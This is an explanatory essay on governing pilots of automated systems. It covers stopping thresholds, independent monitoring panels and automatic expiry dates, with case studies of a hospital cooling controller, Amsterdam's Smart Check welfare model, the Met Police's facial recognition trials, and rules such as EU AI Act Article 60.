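The hospital could end the test on day 120 if the chance of a go decision is below 10% even on the hopeful assumption, which happens when the measured saving is under 0.8%. This rule would end the test two months early for 64% of useless controllers. It would do the same for about 3% of controllers that truly save 5%, but nearly all of those would have missed the go threshold in October.

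But many of them would have ended in the amend range. The body should therefore be free to choose amend on day 120, so the supplier can start repairs in August instead of waiting for the October result.

On day 60 the same rule would end the test only if the learned controller appeared to use 5% more electricity than the old rules. If impatient managers instead dropped any controller whose measured savings were below 3.5% that day, they would have about a 31% chance of dropping one that truly saves 5%. The A/B testing study likewise found that careless stopping for futility left tests with much lower power than their designers intended.

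### Independent monitoring boards

In a large clinical trial, the people running the trial recruit patients and collect data but usually don't see the early results. A separate statistician prepares a confidential comparison of the treatments for a data monitoring committee. The committee is a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, sometimes with an ethicist or a patient representative, who have no financial interest in the outcome. It reviews deaths, side effects and the main results for each treatment, and can recommend that the trial continue, change, pause or stop. The organisation paying for the trial, or its steering committee, makes the final decision.

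Keeping interim results secret protects the rest of the trial. Doctors who heard that a new drug was doing better might stop enrolling patients because they could be given the old one. In the cooling plant, a supplier who learned in June that its controller was saving only 2% would have a reason to press for looser temperature limits. Operators can read the electricity meters, but with daily noise of 12%, the readings don't tell them much without the weather-adjusted comparison.

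Committees treat statistical limits as guidance, because a large saving can come with an unforeseen problem. That discretion is valuable, but it also lets a committee explain away an awkward result. The hospital can ask for a written reason whenever the committee departs from a limit.

This arrangement is cheap to copy in a pilot. The hospital could recruit an engineer from another hospital, a theatre nurse from outside the project and a statistician from a nearby university. Three meetings of three hours each, at £60 an hour per person, would cost £1,620, or about 8% of the controller's annual licence fee. The supplier would answer questions at the start of each meeting and then leave. The hospital's operations director would make the final choice, or a named deputy would if the director were absent. If neither acted, the plan's expiry date would apply.

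A small outside panel won't notice everything, and its members depend on the data they receive, which is another reason for the tamper-proof temperature log. They also need to be willing to accept either result. An adviser who thinks hospitals should never use learned controllers may be right, and may have useful objections to the design, but can't judge neutrally whether this one saved 5%.

### The decision record

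The panel should write down what it knew and what it chose at each decision point. The analyst can fill in the limits before the pilot starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit. The record for day 120 might read:

As of 28 August, we have 60 days of data per controller, all on version 1.3. The measured saving is 2.9%. The limit for expanding today is 5.4%, and the limit for ending the test is 0.8%. The average daily peak rose by 0.04°C. There was one suspension, for four days in July, after a sensor failed. We recommend continuing to day 182. One member wanted to require operator approval above 30°C for the rest of the pilot, but the other two disagreed because no breach had followed a large change in temperature. The next decision is due on day 182 or 30 November.

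As long as the panel recommended continuing the pilot, it would tell the operations director only that and keep this record to itself until the end. If it recommended anything else, the director would see the figures and add the final decision and the reasons for it to the record. Including the dissent lets the next review check whether the dissenting member was right.

### Updates during the pilot

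The record names the software version because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Suppose the controller saves 8% for its first 50 days, and then an update cuts the true saving to 2% for the remaining 41. The average would be about 5.3%, which comfortably passes, although the version the hospital is about to expand saves only 2%. Comparing the two periods would often miss the change, because with so few days a drop of six points would be statistically significant only about 39% of the time.

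| Approach | What the final result describes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | The version the organisation tested | Known faults stay in place until the end |
| Restart the count after each change | The latest version | The pilot may never collect enough data |
| Agree permitted changes beforehand | The system together with its agreed method of changing | Someone has to foresee the changes and design tests for them |

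Freezing the system is the best choice for a six-month pilot of a finished product. The exception is a dangerous fault, which the supplier has to fix at once, even if the hospital then has to start counting again.

Freezing a controller that learns continuously would change what it is. The engineers in the BCOOLER trials retrained theirs every day, so they were in effect testing a training procedure. With a controller like this, the hospital can freeze the training procedure, meaning the code, the kinds of data and the goal, and let the controller's internal values change.

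The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal version of the third approach, called a predetermined change control plan, for medical devices. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need the usual review.

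The hospital could allow daily retraining and security patches on similar terms. Before installing a patch, the supplier would run the old and new versions on the same 30 days of stored readings. If the water temperatures they proposed never differed by more than 0.1°C, the count would continue. A new sensor, a different goal or a looser limit on the plant would restart it. This test takes little work and catches accidental changes, but it can't show how a controller that behaves differently would affect the building, because the stored readings were taken while the plant followed the old version's settings.

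### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's pilot of a model for screening welfare applications ended in a decision, and the city gave outsiders unusually good access to the evidence. But people who have studied the pilot disagree about whether the model worked.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56 as worth investigating. Investigators could then ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, an employee first checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, and a person made the final decision on benefits.

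City officials wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. They also wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups, so they measured bias by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

Which group the original model treated worse depended on the measure of fairness. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants did worse by the city's measure. But among the applicants it flagged, the flag was wrong for 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch, so the Dutch did worse by that measure. When groups differ in how often their applications have problems, improving one measure of fairness generally worsens another. The city at least chose its measure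 openly and gave a reason for it.

### The bias tests and the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly select non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly select people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, whose errors disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

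The data scientists then changed the weight of each past case in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more to those whose files had not. They did the opposite for Western applicants. On the earlier applications, this nearly removed the gap between the two groups. Internal tests also suggested that the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

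The model scored nearly 1,600 applications in the live pilot between spring and late summer 2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch applicants were worse off than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, and the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

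The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method and reduced false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is better supported, because Lighthouse Reports publishes its data and the city's summary gives no figures. But Lighthouse Reports depended on the city to run its tests, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

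Part of the disagreement probably comes from the lack of a clear baseline. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application at the same time. Both could be describing the check in the city's register, in which an employee looked at the applications the model had flagged. An employee who knows the model has flagged an application doesn't provide an independent comparison.

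The sample was also small for measuring bias. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. Women's true risk of being wrongly flagged could then be anywhere from 8% lower than men's to 61% higher. The city and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether that result was inconclusive or worrying. Detecting such a gap with 80% power would take about 6,400 applications. Testing many groups also adds false alarms, just as repeated looks at the data do. The city gave Lighthouse Reports results for eight groupings, and eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference about a third of the time.

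### Who stopped Smart Check, and on what grounds

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city could not meet "with certainty" its condition that the model must not discriminate. Council members, who had learned of the project only in the month it was due to launch, backed his decision in April 2024.

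The project team had wanted about 12 more months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city couldn't rule out that the model was discriminating, but he didn't think this was a reason to scrap it. If the gap was as uncertain as in the example above, 12 months was about the right length, because at the pilot's pace it would have brought the total to roughly 6,400 applications. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the cut-off score, though Lighthouse found the new bias harder to explain.

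But a longer test would have exposed thousands more people to possible wrongful investigation. Raising the cut-off would also have created a new version, and the city had just seen that evidence from its last revision carried over badly to live use.

The critics had opposed the pilot before there were any results. The Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. The city removed some variables, including age, in response to the Council's objections. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project in early November 2023 because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown that it needed the model. Both arguments would apply even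 to a more accurate model, so the city couldn't have resolved them by collecting more data and needed to settle them before it started the pilot.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that officials ended the project as political pressure grew. This fits the alderman's explanation, which partly concerned the criticism he would have faced.

The city had set goals beforehand, but apparently no thresholds. Its published aims, none of which included a number, were to detect more unlawful applications, reduce the proportion of false positives, reduce bias and make decisions easier to explain. The register recorded only that the city would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better. The condition on discrimination came closest to a real stop rule, but no amount of data can prove with certainty that a model doesn't discriminate. A usable version might have required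 that no group be more than 25% more likely than another to be wrongly flagged, even at the upper end of the confidence interval.

With such a limit, the city could also have held its caseworkers to the same standard. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the pilot was also a decision to return to a process with its own biases. If the city had randomly assigned half the applications to caseworkers and half to the model, it could have compared the two directly, although each group would have had only about 800 applicants. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

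## What happens when the time runs out

Amsterdam's pilot ended because an alderman chose to end it. It is rarely safe to assume that someone will do this, but a pilot with an expiry date ends without anyone having to decide.

### The argument for automatic expiry

The argument runs as follows.

1. A running system needs no decision to continue, but somebody has to decide to stop it.
2. The people who could stop it often have to answer for having started it, so they are slow to call it a failure.
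3. Pilots usually produce mixed results, which don't force anyone to act.
4. A pilot with mixed results will therefore tend to become permanent, unless its permission ends by itself.

The claim about continuing is easy to accept for software, which keeps running as long as somebody pays for the server and the licence. If the licence renews automatically, even the annual bill doesn't prompt a decision.

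The claim that results are usually mixed is based on examples and arithmetic, not on a count of pilots. Supporters and critics of Smart Check could both cite some of its results, and the same was true of the DWP's advances model. Under the hospital's thresholds, a controller that truly saves 2.5% gets an "amend" result in about half of pilots. The table shows how often the hospital would still be using the controller afterwards if nobody acted on that result.

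| True saving | No expiry | Expiry | Expiry, with one retest after an "amend" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 2.5% | 80% | 29% | 43% |
| 5% | 99% | 80% | 95% |

Without an expiry date, the controller keeps running unless it clearly fails. The hospital would then keep a useless controller more than a quarter of the time, and in four cases out of five it would keep one that costs £10,000 a year more than it saves. With an expiry date, the hospital would remove a worthwhile controller one time in five. Allowing a single retest of the same length would keep most of these worthwhile controllers and let through very few useless ones.

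### Whether people stick with projects they started

The claim about responsibility is the most doubtful part of the argument. Psychologists call the behaviour escalation of commitment: putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) asked 240 business students to play managers investing a company's money. Some chose the first investment and others inherited it. They then learned whether it had gone well or badly, and decided how much more to invest. The students responsible for a failing choice invested the most.

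Later attempts to replicate this finding have been less successful. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports no sign of the effect among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a study with a plan registered before data collection, found partial support. Role-play also leaves out what a real manager stands to lose, which could make the effect stronger or weaker at work.

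Concern for their reputation may be a better reason to expect managers to be reluctant to end a pilot. In three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants, *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found that people place more trust in decision makers who escalate their commitment. If that holds in offices, ending a pilot hurts a manager's reputation, even if the manager has no emotional attachment to the project.

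The case for an expiry date needs only the weaker claim that nobody gains much by stopping a pilot with mixed results, and that whoever stops it takes on work and possible blame. Some people will stop one anyway, as Amsterdam's alderman did. Training managers to decide better is a less certain remedy than an expiry date, which works whatever the manager is thinking. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt to replicate an experiment on holding decision makers accountable for how they decide.

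### The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) tested live facial recognition in public ten times between August 2016 and February 2019, nine times in London and once at the port of Hull. Cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When the software finds a match, it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

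Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) describes the last six of these deployments, which the University of Essex researchers observed from start to finish. The Met wanted to learn when facial recognition could be "a viable and effective policing tactic", and to evaluate its use for tracing wanted people and making public events safer. Its documents mixed these research questions with ordinary policing aims, such as disrupting crime and reassuring communities.

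The force had a clear plan for evaluating how well the system performed, what affected its performance and which features were missing. But Fussey and Murray found no comparable plan for judging whether the system was useful to the police, and no markers of success. The Met doesn't appear to have measured whether the cameras reassured anybody. Even a perfect technical result wouldn't have settled the main question of whether the system was useful, because an accurate system can still occupy 20 officers for an afternoon and find nobody they couldn't have found otherwise.

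It is also unclear why the Met began with real police operations. The London Policing Ethics Panel pointed out that the force could have measured error rates on volunteers. The Met ran one volunteer-only test in April 2019, after the public deployments were over. The Met's evaluators replied, reasonably, that they learned little about policing from such an artificial setting. Still, a volunteer test in 2016 could have measured the basic error rates before officers stopped anyone.

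In the six observed deployments, Fussey and Murray counted 42 alerts that they could analyse. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had correctly identified eight and misidentified 14.

Only eight of the 42 alerts (19%) were verifiably correct, which the press reported as the system being wrong in four out of five cases. That overstates what the data show, because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers let pass or the four they lost. If the software had been right about all 20, its accuracy would have been 67%, although the true figure was probably much closer to 19%. The share of completed stops that found the right person, 36%, is more reliable, but with only 22 stops the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 57%. Supporters of the technology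 prefer to divide the false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gives a tiny error rate because the cameras scan thousands of faces an hour. All these figures come from the same few afternoons, and the Met hadn't said in advance which of them it would base any decision on.

The trials had no clear end either. The ten deployments took up 13 days spread over two and a half years. The watchlist grew from 266 people at the first deployment to 2,401, its largest size, in January 2019. Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, told MPs in March 2019 that police tended to see a trial as "something you try before you use it operationally". In his view, a trial ends with an evidence-based decision about whether to go forward. Three months after the last public deployment, when the ethics panel published its final report, the Met still said it would carry out the panel's recommendations "as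 we continue to trial the technology", according to the Greater London Authority's *Independent panel delivers report on police's use*.

### The Met's reply and the move to permanent use

The Met saw a draft of the Essex report and chose not to respond to it. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that the force attacked the findings after the report was published and maintained that the pilot had been a success. A senior officer told The Justice Gap that he was "extremely disappointed" with the report's "negative and unbalanced tone", that the pilot had a legal basis, and that the public would expect the police to try new methods. Nobody could disprove the claim of success, because the pilot had led to some arrests of wanted people and the plan didn't state how many would be too few.

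In January 2020 the Met announced that it would use live facial recognition in everyday operations. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, later carried out the most thorough independent test of the software for the Met and South Wales Police. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) appeared more than three years after the announcement. Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met* reports that, at a threshold setting of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the people it should have and wrongly matched 0.017% of the others, or about one person in 6,000.

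By then the technology was much better than the version in the trials, and the Met's recent figures are better still. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that the force counted 12 false alerts from more than 3 million faces scanned in 2025, and over 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. A rate of one wrong match in 6,000 faces would have produced about 500 false alerts. A stricter setting or a different way of counting may explain the difference. *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*, by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the cameras, puts the number of faces scanned that year at 4.2 million.

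The courts have considered whether the Met's policy on live facial recognition is lawful, but not whether the cameras are a good use of officers' time, which the trials left open. Shaun Thompson, a youth worker whom officers wrongly stopped in February 2024, brought a case with Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch. The High Court dismissed it in April 2026. Clarke's *Pair lose High Court challenge against Met use of Live Facial Recognition* quotes the judges as finding that the policy gives people an adequate indication of when police will use the cameras. Thompson wants to appeal, and the government has promised to put a legal framework before Parliament. For now, the police work under rules they have written themselves, as Ball (2026) explains in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*.

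Meanwhile the Met has run another pilot, with cameras fixed to lampposts in Croydon, in south London. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in six months and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 passers-by. The force then announced it would extend the cameras to the West End. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) quotes critics who accuse the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) lists permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December. The arrests may well be worthwhile, but the total doesn't show how many of those people the police would have found without the cameras, or what else officers could have done with the time.

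An expiry date alone would probably not have changed the outcome in 2020. The Met openly decided to move to everyday use, and it could have renewed its own permission just as easily. Expiry would have made a difference only alongside a threshold and a decision by someone outside the project. Suppose the plan had required at least half of all stops to find the right person. Eight out of 22 stops falls short, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 50%, so the fair result would have been "amend". The Met could then have tested the better software on more alerts, and the software might well have passed.

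The force's current policy also shows how a review date differs from an expiry date. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the policy was due for review in March 2026, but the existing documents stay in force in the meantime, so a late review does not stop the force from using the cameras.

### What the law does if nobody decides

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a true expiry. Article 60, as adopted in 2024, lets companies test high-risk AI systems on real work before the systems meet the Act's full requirements. A test may last only as long as it needs to, up to six months. The company can extend it once, by up to six more months, if it first notifies the authority and explains why. After that, it has to bring the system into line with the Act or stop using it.

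Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added *Article 60a*, which covers tests of AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as vehicles and aircraft. Countries can choose whether to allow these tests. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 60a*, countries that allow them must apply most of Article 60's conditions, including the time limit, and the company must agree a plan for the test's objectives, methods and duration with the authority.

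A pilot that runs only occasionally needs an end date and a limit on the number of deployments or cases. Under a six-month limit with a six-month extension, the Met's trials would have had to end in August 2017, during the second of their ten deployments and after about four days of use.

American law on Medicare pilots puts the burden of proof in the right place but sets no date. The text is in Social Security Administration's *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation*, which reproduces section 1115A of the Social Security Act. The health secretary must terminate or modify a pilot unless, once testing has begun, the secretary expects it to meet one of three tests:

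- It improves the quality of care without increasing spending.
- It reduces spending without reducing the quality of care.
- It does both, improving care and reducing spending.

Medicare's chief actuary has to certify the part about spending. The amendments listed in that copy, the latest from 2018, left these tests alone.

This is a strong default on paper, since a pilot with mixed results must end or change, but the secretary still has to act. The section sets no deadline for the finding, and it bars the courts from reviewing how long a pilot lasts or whether it should have ended. It also lets the secretary modify a pilot any number of times, so a weak one can continue through repeated changes. WISeR's end date, the close of 2031, comes from the pilot's own design. The rules for expansion are tighter. The secretary would have to find that a national version of WISeR would not "deny or limit"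 anyone's coverage, which critics of prior authorisation would certainly dispute.

US federal agencies may even have an incentive to keep a system in the pilot stage. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), exempts limited pilots from its minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output can seriously affect people's rights or safety. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists several of these practices, including checks on a system's continuing effects, trained human oversight, and appeals for people affected by its decisions. Without an exemption, an agency has to pause or end any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

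The exemption is reasonable because an agency that had to build a full appeals process before a three-week test would run very few tests. But it also means that an agency takes on new duties on the day it stops calling its system a pilot. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines a pilot as a use in "a limited test or pilot capacity", without specifying a number of months or cases. This doesn't prove that agencies prolong pilots to avoid the duties, but outsiders can look for signs of it in the annual lists where agencies have to mark each AI use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. If a system is still marked as a pilot in its third annual list, it is worth asking the agency why.

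| | If nobody acts | Time limit | How the system can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 60 | Permission to test ends | Six months, plus one extension of up to six | It meets the Act's full requirements |
| Section 1115A | The pilot keeps running, although the secretary has a duty to end or change it | None | The secretary and the actuary expect it to pass, or the secretary modifies it |
| M-25-21 | The pilot keeps its exemption while it counts as limited | None in the reporting definition | It stays limited, or takes on the minimum practices |

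Of the three, only Article 60 gives the right result when everyone forgets about the pilot.

### When people have come to rely on the system

Switching a system off can hurt people who rely on it. If Utah let Doctronic's 12-month term lapse, patients who had been renewing their prescriptions through the software would need a doctor again, and some may have signed up because they couldn't easily see one. This is the most serious objection to automatic expiry. An organisation that ignores it will renew a poor system because it no longer has an alternative.

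The organisation can prevent this by limiting how many people join. Suppose a clinic's doctors could take back ten patients a day on top of their normal work, and each software renewal provides 90 days of medicine. If the renewals are spread evenly, the doctors can take back 900 patients without anyone running out of medicine. With 2,000 patients in the pilot, about 1,100 would run out before a doctor could take them back. So the pilot shouldn't enrol more patients than staff can take back in the time one renewal lasts.

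The old way of working also has to stay usable. Somebody has to keep the budget for the staff who did the job before and update the old forms and rules when anything changes. At least once during the pilot, the organisation should go back to the old way for a few days with normal workloads. If this rehearsal goes badly, the organisation learns that it depends on the system while it still has time to reduce that dependence. On the day they join, patients should be told when the pilot ends and who will look after them then.

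Expiry could also remove a good system by accident, perhaps because the one person who can renew it is ill. Appointing a deputy and sending a reminder 30 days beforehand removes most of this risk. If the system does lapse and there is a tested baseline to return to, the organisation loses a few weeks of benefit. Leaving a bad system on by accident can do much more harm, because nothing alerts anyone to the mistake.

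### One extension, for a named result

A deadline can also end a pilot just before it has collected enough evidence to be useful. Smart Check's team needed roughly another year of applications to tell whether the model treated women worse than men. Likewise, a hospital that runs a pilot through three rainy months could learn nothing about heatwaves. Refusing every extension would waste the data already collected in such pilots.

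But a team can always find something more to learn, so the plan should allow one extension and require the request to state four things:

- the result that is missing
- why the pilot didn't produce it
- how much more data it will take, with an end date
- what result would end the pilot

"We need more time to realise the benefits" is an inadequate request because it gives no missing evidence, end date or condition for stopping. A proper request from the Met in 2019 might have read: "We have only 22 completed stops, too few to judge accuracy. We will continue until we have 100, or until 31 December. If fewer than half find the right person, we will stop." With 100 stops, the margin of error would have fallen from about 19 percentage points to about ten.

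Someone outside the project should decide on any request for an extension before the permission runs out. If no decision has been made by then, the system should go back to the baseline, so that a slow reply doesn't extend the pilot. The time limit must also cover pilots restarted under a new name. A new pilot is justified when it is meant to answer a new question, as the Met's test of fixed cameras arguably was, but the team should have to state that question.

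### The cooling plant's expiry clause

The hospital already knows that its pilot will end without winter results, because the 182 days run from May to the end of October. The plant still has to cool operating theatres and equipment in winter.

Winter matters because the supplier charges £20,000 for the whole year. Suppose the plant uses £260,000 of electricity from May to October and £140,000 in the other six months. If the controller ran only in summer, it would have to save 7.7% to cover the licence. A 4% summer saving would pass the October threshold but is worth only £10,400, so the controller would have to save 6.9% in winter to break even. That is possible, since savings in the BCOOLER experiments were largest in cool weather, but those experiments were in different buildings.

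A winter test from 1 December to 29 April would give 75 more pairs of days and measure the winter saving to within about 3.8 percentage points either way, or £5,400 a year. With both seasons, the hospital's estimate of the annual saving has a standard error of about £5,400. It could therefore require a measured saving of £15,500 a year. A controller that truly saves 5% all year would reach this 80% of the time. The clause might read:

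The learned controller may set the plant's temperatures until we have 182 days of data or until 30 November, whichever comes first. The monitor will then return the plant to the old rules without needing anyone's approval. The controller may run again only after the operations director or the named deputy signs a licence renewal that states an end date.

The director may extend the pilot once, on the advice of the outside panel. If the summer results pass, the extension runs from 1 December to 29 April and measures the winter saving. If they show that the controller needs changes, the extension starts on the following 1 May and tests the changed controller for a year, to cover every season. We will not extend the pilot for any other reason or restart it under another name.

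At the end of the extension, we will license the controller for one year if it has saved at least £15,500 a year and kept temperatures within their margin. Otherwise it stays off. Throughout the pilot, an engineer who can run the plant on the old rules will be on call, and we will update those rules whenever the plant changes.

The supplier shouldn't be able to change the date in the monitor. After the hospital buys a licence, it should still use the old rules occasionally, perhaps on one randomly chosen day a month. If the controller saves £20,000 a year, those 12 days cost about £660 in lost savings. They keep the operators in practice and give the hospital a few recent days to compare with the controller's when the licence comes up for renewal.
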